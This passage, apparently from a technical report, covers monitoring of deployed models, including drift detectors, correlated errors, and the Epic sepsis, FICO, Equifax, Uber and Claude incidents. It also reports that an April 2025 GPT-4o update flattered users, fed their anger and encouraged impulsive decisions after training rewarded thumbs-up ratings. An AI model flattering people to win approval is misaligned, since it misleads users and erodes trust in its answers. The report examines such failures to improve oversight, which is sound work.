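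Farran compared a betting test with seven common detectors on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 healthy cases followed by 2,500 after a change. With their default settings, four of the seven raised a false alarm in more than 90% of the streams. The betting test raised one in 3.8% and caught the change in all the others. It took 77 cases on average to detect a sudden, general change and 1,919 to detect one that began in a small part of the data and spread. A detector called ADWIN did better on every measure, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams and average delays of 27 and 115 cases for the two kinds of change. Unlike the betting test, however, ADWIN has no guarantee on false alarms in longer streams. That guarantee is most useful when a team can't test in advance how a detector will behave over years of use.

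### Real changes that do no harm

None of these remedies stops an alarm about a change that is real but harmless. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two models that read chest X-rays. They altered the features that reach each model's last layer, but only in ways that this layer ignores, so the answers stayed the same. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. With 30 ordinary alterations, such as blur and noise, the alarm rates were 97% for the feature monitor and 52% for the output monitor.

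Monitoring a model's outputs avoids some needless alarms but can miss concept drift, because the outputs can stay stable while the correct answers change. If correct answers are available, a team can monitor the error rate and tolerate a small increase. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a rule that raises an alarm only when the lowest plausible current error rate exceeds the highest plausible original rate by more than a set tolerance. If the highest plausible original rate is 8% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the lowest plausible current rate must be above 10% to trigger an alarm. *WATCH* (2025) describes a method that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and reserves alarms for harmful ones.

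### Checks that fail together

Running several checks catches more malfunctions if the checks miss different ones. If three checks each catch 70% of malfunctions and fail independently, only 2.7% (0.3³) of malfunctions get past all three. If the checks all miss the same malfunctions, 30% still go undetected. More checks can also mean more false alarms. If three checks each have an independent 5% false alarm rate, the chance that at least one flags a working model is about 14%.

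Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran the programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

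Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Several programmers had made the same mistakes, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately tend to make mistakes on the same parts.

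The experiment used one problem, fairly small programs and mostly inexperienced programmers. Supporters of the technique disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defended it. The researchers had concluded only that calculations can overstate the reliability of multiple versions if they assume the versions fail independently, not that multiple versions are useless. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

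Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A language model that grades another can therefore mark a wrong answer as correct because it makes the same mistake. In the study, graders overrated models less accurate than themselves.

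Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

### How a shared error hides a fault

If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ on yes-or-no questions, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of cases that both get wrong is:

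both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* uses this formula for false claims that two models both accept. Suppose the deployed kidney model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients and the comparison model about 50:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Only the deployed model wrong | 95 | 75 | 50 |
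| Only the comparison model wrong | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Disagreements | 140 | 100 | 50 |

The error rates are the same in every column, but the number of hidden errors varies tenfold. If the laboratory then changes its units, and both models learned from records in the old units, they may both start to miss the same 80 patients with failing kidneys. In the middle column, the deployed model's errors would rise from 100 to 180 and the comparison model's from 50 to 130, but the models would still disagree about 100 patients, so a monitor that counts disagreements would show nothing unusual.

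Choosing a comparison model from another developer may do little to reduce shared errors. In tests of 15 language models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Much of the overlap came from the models' individual error rates, so a more accurate comparison model can be better than one that is less similar.

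A consistency test can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If two models each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

### Failures in small groups

A failure at the clinic that supplies 3% of the hospital's patients barely changes the overall error rate. Among 400 patients, about 12 come from that clinic, so a rise in its error rate from 7% to 50% adds about five errors to the usual 28. An alarm based on the hospital's total, with a false alarm rate of about 5%, would catch the failure only about a quarter of the time. An alarm set to go off at four or more errors among the clinic's 12 patients would catch it about 93% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

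Smaller changes in small groups are much harder to detect. Kundu and colleagues found that the model did notably worse on certain groups than on others despite good overall results. Their larger dataset has 7,346 mammograms with suspicious findings, and the model detected 68% of them. Only 19 of the 7,346 came from American Indian or Alaska Native patients. With 19 images, the standard error of a 68% detection rate is about 11 percentage points, compared with half a point for the whole set. The true uncertainty is greater, since some images come from the same patient.

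Monitoring each group separately also brings back the problem of repeated testing. With 20 independent groups and a false alarm rate of 5% for each, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is 64%. The hospital may do better to monitor only a few groups, chosen in advance because a failure in them is especially likely or harmful.

### How many cases drift detection needs

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested a drift detector using about 239,000 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. The detector compared new images and a model's outputs with earlier ones, without using correct answers. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, although the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

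To find out how many images the detector needed, researchers replaced a growing share of a normal sample with X-rays of men. With 500 images, the detector never reached the usual 5% significance level, even when they replaced half of the sample. With 4,000 images, it reached that level once they had replaced 40%. A large hospital might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

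The detector was also more sensitive to some groups than to others. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to raise an alarm, but with patients over 65 it took 30%. This may be partly because 62% of the patients were already over 65, though a similar explanation didn't hold for inpatients and outpatients. A hospital can't assume that a detector tested on one kind of change will detect another equally well.

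Other studies needed far fewer images. Badea and colleagues compared samples of 200, and the Detectron often succeeded with ten tissue images. But blur or a different microscope affects every image, while a new mix of patients changes only how often each kind of image occurs.

### Measuring a monitoring system with known faults

Most teams see too few real malfunctions to measure how often their checks catch one, so engineers can insert faults on purpose. The hospital could copy a year of patient records, choose a random day, and convert every later creatinine value to the wrong units. The engineers would run the copy through the whole monitoring system. An alarm before the chosen day is false, and the time from that day to the first later alarm is the detection delay. They would repeat this with other days and faults, including faults that affect only a few patients.

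Ackerman and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits but left one digit out of the training data. They then fed the model 50 batches of familiar digits, followed by 50 batches that included the missing one. In some runs the new digit appeared suddenly, in others gradually, and in others it disappeared again after 15 batches. A detector that needs a long run of evidence may do well when the new digit appears suddenly and stays, but fail when it soon disappears.

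The number of inserted faults limits how much we can conclude from the result. If a system catches all 20, its power could still be as low as 86%, because a system with that power would catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

Artificial faults can also make a monitoring system look better than it is, because many are too obvious. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested a monitor by replacing adults' chest X-rays with children's or with other kinds of X-ray. A monitor that catches such obvious changes may still miss a slightly miscalibrated scanner. Engineers also tend to insert faults they have already thought of and designed the checks to catch.

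The healthy data can also be too easy. Singh drew each day's cases at random from the same dataset, and Farran's artificial streams were stable until the change. Real hospital data vary with weekends, holidays and flu seasons, so a detector that raises few false alarms in such tests may raise many on the wards. Inserting harmless changes, as Badea and colleagues did, helps to measure this.

A hospital can also replay real faults from its past, such as a new laboratory code that slowly lowered one blood test's results. This is more realistic, but the hospital will have few such faults on record, and only those that somebody noticed.

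## Use in hospitals, banks and vehicles

The checks a team can use depend on how soon it learns the correct answers, whether it can write rules for the outputs, whether it is allowed to retrain the model and can afford to, and how quickly a wrong output does harm.

| | Hospitals | Banks | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Days for acute illness, years for some other conditions | Weeks for card fraud, months or years for loans | Often seconds, as the car gets closer |
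| Output rules | Some, but unusual patients break them | Few for a single score, more for daily totals | Many, from physics and from comparing sensors |
| Retraining | Often cheap, but a new version may need approval | Affordable, but the bank must validate the new model | Expensive, and too slow to help on the road |
| Time to react | Minutes to days | Days for most faults | Fractions of a second to a few seconds |

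A hospital needs approval mainly when it wants to repair a malfunctioning model by putting a new one into use. If it trains a model only for comparison and no one acts on the output, no patient's treatment changes, so the hospital needs little more than the right to use the patient records.

### A sepsis model in the pandemic

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model's score from 0 to 100 is the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours.

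The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the sepsis model in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the model was raising spurious alerts because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients. A fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many patients had a fever because of COVID-19. This was concept drift as well as a change in the mix of patients, because a fever was now weaker evidence of sepsis.

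Nurses were the ones who noticed. They complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's:

| Week | Patients | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
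|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First week of COVID-19 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Second week | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Third week | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Fourth week | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Part of this rise was unrelated to the model, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and many healthier patients stayed away. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day. Some of these were probably correct, because the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures can't show how many alerts were false.

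A simple rule could have raised an alarm before the hospital acted. The share of patients with an alert varied little in the eight weeks before the first case, and a limit three standard deviations above the average for those weeks would have been about 10.3%. The share passed that limit in the second week, when it was 10.6%. A similar limit on the number of alerts would have been about 1,047 a day, which the hospitals passed only in the fourth week, when Michigan paused its alerts.

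The earlier alarm would have been harder to interpret, because the wards had fewer patients but the number of alerts had not yet risen. These limits also use combined figures from 24 hospitals. The share at a single hospital varies more, so its limit would have to be higher.

Retraining could hardly have helped in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, because a comparison model would have needed the records of many COVID-19 patients for whom doctors had already confirmed or ruled out sepsis. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of a German hospital's records, notes that nobody could foresee how much the data would change, so engineers could adjust their models only afterwards.

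A test against known outcomes could have raised doubts about the model before the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an outside evaluation in which the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the evaluation used Michigan's records from 2018 and 2019. The vendor replied that the researchers had caused many false alarms by setting the alert threshold too low. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more patients.

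### Other changes in hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated using a detector at seven Toronto hospitals. The detector, which needs no ground truth, compared a model's predictions of death for recent patients with those for earlier ones. When the researchers treated the pandemic as a single period, the detector found no significant change. With a moving window of 14 days, it found one in April 2020, the month Michigan's hospital acted on its nurses' complaints. Updating the model whenever the detector raised an alarm improved its predictions during the pandemic.

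The detector's other alarms were hard to predict from a list of changes at the hospitals. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test, and the detector found no shift. At another hospital, it found shifts when the volume of two common blood tests changed. After those shifts, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases was 0.12 lower.

Retraining is more useful against slow drift, because a hospital has time to collect outcomes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. At an alert threshold of 10%, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients from 2017 to 2019. Few nurses would notice such a small change over nine years, but a comparison model trained on recent patients might reveal it.

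The recorded diagnoses can also change. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* reports that recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight when the US government introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis, while recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. A model trained after the change would disagree with an older one even if patients' illnesses had not changed. The hospital would have to check a sample of charts against a fixed medical definition of sepsis to find out which model was right.

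Known-answer tests avoid this problem if the cases are clear enough, and a few cases are enough to reveal a gross failure. *Shift Happens*, by Halamka and Cerrato of the Mayo Clinic's technology arm, describes a vendor that ran its stroke-detection model on scans of ten patients known to have had strokes. The model found one. A model that detects half of all strokes would find at most one in ten only about 1% of the time. To protect patients, the clinic that took the scans had used a quarter of the usual radiation dose, which made the images noisier than those the model had learned from.

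### Planned updates to medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed makers to have a predetermined change control plan approved with the device and then make the changes in the plan without a new application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should list the planned changes, explain how the maker will retrain and test the model, and assess the risks. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider planned before the first assessment.

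Such a plan suits regular retraining on data from newer patients. In an emergency, a hospital can usually stop using the model, as Michigan's did.

The FDA's position on monitoring is less settled. Device makers must report malfunctions that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if they happened again, but they can't report a failure that nobody has noticed. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift.

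### Fraud scores when shopping moved online

FICO, a US credit-scoring company, sells software that scores card payments from 1 to 999, where a higher score means fraud is more likely. The software covers about two billion cards. When shops closed in early 2020, people bought more online. Fraud had always been more common in online payments, so the scores of legitimate payments rose.

*When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans*, a Reuters story reprinted by Prothom Alo, gives FICO's account of how a team of 20 analysts responded to alarms about unusual buying patterns. The analysts warned that the software was about to make banks refuse millions of legitimate purchases. FICO advised its US clients to review and reject only payments that scored above 900, instead of 850. This spared them from reviewing 67% of the legitimate payments above the old threshold.

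FICO decided against retraining the model because shopping habits were changing too fast. Waiting made sense too because banks often learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes a payment, and a model trained on April purchases might have been out of date by June. A bank can also change a threshold within minutes and undo the change just as quickly.

Moving a threshold works only if the model still ranks cases well. Suppose the switch to online shopping raised the fraud score of a typical legitimate payment from 800 to 870 and that of a typical fraudulent one from 880 to 950. A threshold of 850 used to separate the two, and a threshold of 900 would do so now. Moving the threshold would have helped Michigan's hospital less, because its model's AUROC of 0.63 means it ranked patients poorly to begin with.

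FICO says that in the first six months of the pandemic its clients detected 25% more of all US fraud than expected. But the company was judging its own product against its own expectations, and the story includes no figure for how much fraud got through with scores between 850 and 900.

### A frozen date at Equifax

In the spring of 2022, the US credit bureau Equifax sold lenders a large number of wrong credit scores. Official documents show that a coding fault caused the errors. VentureBeat (2022) quoted the head of a company that sells monitoring software, who speculated that data drift was to blame.

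The US consumer-finance regulator's *Consent Order* (CFPB, 2025) found that Equifax changed the code on one of its servers on 17 March 2022. The server then used a fixed date instead of the current one to calculate some of the inputs it fed to scoring models such as FICO's. One of these inputs was whether a person had ever been 60 days late with a credit-card payment. The order describes the faulty code as test code that Equifax had put into a live system. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, but it had earlier called the problem a coding issue (Equifax, 2022).

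More than 600,000 people received credit scores that were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more, presumably including scores that were too high.

According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2024), Equifax began investigating on 22 March, five days after the change. It fixed part of the problem on 6 April and the rest on 8 April, 17 days after the investigation began. On 27 May, seven weeks after the repair, National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) reported that Equifax was telling lenders that about 12% of scores might be affected.

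Waiting for ground truth would have been useless, since borrowers take months or years to repay or default. A comparison model would not have helped much either if it had used the same server, because it would have received the same wrong inputs.

Engineers could have found the fault directly with a consistency test, by calculating the inputs for an unchanged credit file twice, a week apart. Every account should be seven days older the second time, but with a frozen date the ages would stay the same. A rule against impossible values might also have worked, because any account opened after the frozen date would have had a negative age.

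An ordinary known-answer test might have missed the fault. To get the same score every time, the engineers might have set the test's clock to a fixed date as well, which would have made the faulty code look correct.

### What bank supervisors ask for

The Swiss financial regulator FINMA comes closest to listing the checks that this kind of monitoring needs. In FINMA's *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (2024), it reports weaknesses in testing and monitoring at some of the institutions it supervises. It also names useful tests:

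- tests for which the user knows the correct result
- constructed tests that show how a model behaves in borderline cases
- tests with incorrect input data
- comparisons with other models, which may be simpler

FINMA also looked at whether institutions monitor changes in their input data and study the cases in which staff ignored or changed a model's output. Such corrections provide evidence with little extra effort, much like the Michigan nurses' complaints. The document describes what FINMA examined and does not set detailed legal requirements. Switzerland had no law specifically on AI when FINMA published it.

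In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. For some models, it suggests comparisons with other models as a practical way to judge whether the design is sound.

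If a model no longer performs as expected, the guidance allows a bank to adjust the model's output (an overlay), change the model, or redevelop it. FICO's higher threshold had much the same purpose as an overlay. The guidance also applies to models a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The bank can still compare such a model's outputs with what happened to its own customers.

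The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the other two regulators, says the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including those systems.

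The guidance also excludes ordinary rule-based software from its definition of a model. A bank that tested only models under this definition could miss a fault like the one at Equifax, which was in the software that prepared the inputs. But the guidance counts the quality of a model's inputs as a source of risk, so a careful bank would test that software too.

Some supervisors ask banks to decide in advance what they will do when a check fails. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Management and Monitoring* says that institutions should define the conditions for retraining, recalibrating, redeveloping or withdrawing a model, and should record each version of an important model, including any new data used. These version records would make it easier to build a comparison model that differs from the deployed one in only one respect.

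*In data we trust* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026), a Financial Stability Institute paper, examines how authorities in China, the EU, Singapore, the UK and the US supervise the data that financial firms use in AI. The authorities mostly rely on existing guidance that leaves the details to firms. Their expectations still differ between countries but are beginning to converge on data privacy, quality, security and governance. Crisanto and colleagues also warn that firms often can't see what data their AI suppliers use, which makes it harder to tell whether a comparison model is independent.

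### Why a car can't wait for retraining

FICO's analysts had time to discuss what to do, but a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to react. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. After each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. It identified the danger of a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

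Even then, the car did not brake at once, because Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second while it checked the danger. They had worried that false alarms would make it brake hard. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 18 metres in one second. The software alerted the human operator, who had been looking away from the road, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

A stability rule that flags an object whose class keeps changing could have raised an alarm several seconds earlier. The rule would have had to slow the car automatically to be useful, since a log entry would have helped only the investigators. Comparing the camera with the laser scanner is similarly fast, because the car already has both readings.

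The car, a Volvo, also came with its own emergency braking system, but this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with the braking system on. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. An independent check can therefore be valuable even if it is much simpler than the system it checks, as long as it is running when the failure happens.

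Training a comparison model takes far too long to prevent a collision like this. Retraining can still help engineers find the cause afterwards, because they can run different versions of the software on the recorded sensor data. Uber did this with a revised version, which started braking more than four seconds before the time of impact. But the company had changed several things, including the one-second delay, so the result does not show how much any single change would have helped.

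### The EU's duty to monitor after sale

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, under a written plan. The rules for many of these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July 2026 as the publication date of the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect three days later.

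According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new compliance date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The stand-alone systems include AI that assesses people's credit (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those built into products include many medical devices. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that explain how to comply.

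The Act's monitoring duty does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's separate laws on vehicle approval. When the EU updates those laws, it must take account of the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, but these do not include the monitoring duty. Since 2022, however, EU rules on approving fully automated vehicles have required manufacturers to report safety-critical incidents that happen in use.

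## Use on deployed language models

Suppose the invented hospital also uses a language model to turn doctors' notes into letters for patients. It rents the model from a provider, and its software sends requests and receives answers through an API. This model is harder to check than the kidney model because many different letters would suit the same notes, so the hospital can't compare each letter with a single correct one. An output rule can catch a letter that is in the wrong language or leaves out a drug's dose, but not a fluent sentence that gives bad advice.

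The letters also vary by chance. To choose the next token, the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. If the two leading tokens have scores of 2 and 1 and the rest are far behind, the software picks the leading one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at 0.1. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the scores.

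The provider may change the model, the servers or the system prompt (instructions it adds to each conversation) without telling the hospital. The hospital can't fully retrain the model, because only the provider has the training data and enough computers. Some providers let customers fine-tune a copy, which is enough for experiments with matched training sets, but the results still depend on the model the provider supplies.

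### Three faults at once in Claude

In early August 2025, some users complained that the answers from Anthropic's model Claude had got worse. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these from the usual complaints, and began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, attributes the worse answers to three faults in the software and servers that run Claude; the trained models had not changed.

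| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Late August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable token | 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the servers shared their work made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so some people got many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

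Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try changes by hand, and gives a new version to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may miss it. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the mix of symptoms across platforms did not point to a single cause.

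The routing fault would have been hard to measure at first, even with a test on the live servers. If 0.8% of 1,000 test questions went to the wrong servers and the fault spoiled half of those answers, the score would fall by 0.4 percentage points. That is less than the standard error, which is about one point for a model that is right 90% of the time. If 16% of the questions went to the wrong servers, the score would fall by eight points, which would be obvious.

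A workaround had been hiding the compiler bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 after finding that the most probable token occasionally disappeared at a temperature of zero. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper bug. Whether this bug appeared depended on which operations had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so passing a known-answer test once was little evidence that the model was working correctly.

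Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters in model output to its deployment process. It also developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems. Kübler and colleagues recommend using their paired test to check whether a rewrite of the software that runs a model has accidentally made its answers worse.

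### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognized the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward for answers that got a thumbs-up from users. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

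OpenAI's tests of the update mostly gave good results. It had tested the update on fixed sets of questions, including some about behaviour, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured flattery. It had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which were close to what the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both the training and the trial.

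Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It added tests for flattery and said that it would block a release over behaviour problems even if the model's metrics were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release.

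The episode is a good reason to take testers' misgivings seriously, but OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that figure, nobody can say how many sound updates a rule based on such misgivings would delay.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In March 2026, users began complaining about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. According to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and some customers cancelled their subscriptions. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product, which did not affect the API.

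Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic changed its software to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done anything, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

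This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code every day. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so tests that started a new session for each question could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers searched for more than a week before they found the cause. A consistency test that compared the same task with and without a 61-minute pause could have caught the bug, but only if someone had thought to test the effect of idle time.

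The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Drops of this size are easy to miss with a small test set. Suppose a new instruction changes whether the model answers correctly on one in ten questions and lowers its score by three percentage points. By McNemar's test, a drop at least this large would occur by chance 17% of the time with 100 questions, but 0.2% of the time with 1,000.

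Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the Claude Code system prompt. It also said that more of its staff would use the exact same version as customers, and that it would roll out changes more gradually when they might reduce quality.

### Detecting a silent change from outside

A customer can check whether a deployed model has changed without waiting for the provider to report it. The simplest method is to send the same prompts at two different times, collect many answers each time, and test whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution. The customer doesn't need to know the correct answers. After the 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) developed this method into a formal statistical test.

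Their test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates:

distance = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at only nine. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If the model had not changed, answers from different sets would be about as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance would be close to zero. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the distance.

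Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that ran at lower numerical precision or watermarked their text with a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-made. It was much weaker against the mildest reduction in precision. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with code.

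In the summer of 2024, researchers checked 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as one provider offers it. All of them supplied versions of Meta's Llama, whose parameters are public, so the researchers could run the original themselves and compare the outputs. Their test flagged 11 of the 31 as different, and each check cost less than a dollar. If a model's parameters are secret, a customer can only compare its answers with earlier ones from the same provider.

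*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three resellers that claim to offer official models. At one, the answers labelled GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed significantly from the official models' answers on two sets of questions. The paper also warns that passing the test does not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the answers in the sample.

### Tracking token probabilities

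At a dollar per check, a single audit is cheap, but hourly checks cost $8,760 a year. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, and these contain much more information than the answer alone. Suppose a change lowers the probability of one token from 37% to 30%. A customer who sees only the chosen tokens would need several hundred answers before and after the change to detect it reliably. The logarithm falls from about −1.0 to −1.2, which may be visible after a few requests.

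Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" to each version of a model ten times, asking for one token each time. They average each token's log probability over the ten replies, then average the absolute differences between the versions across all tokens. To see how large a difference chance can produce, they shuffle the replies between the versions.

To compare methods, they made 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, for example by fine-tuning them briefly or deleting a few parameters. Each method used ten answers per prompt:

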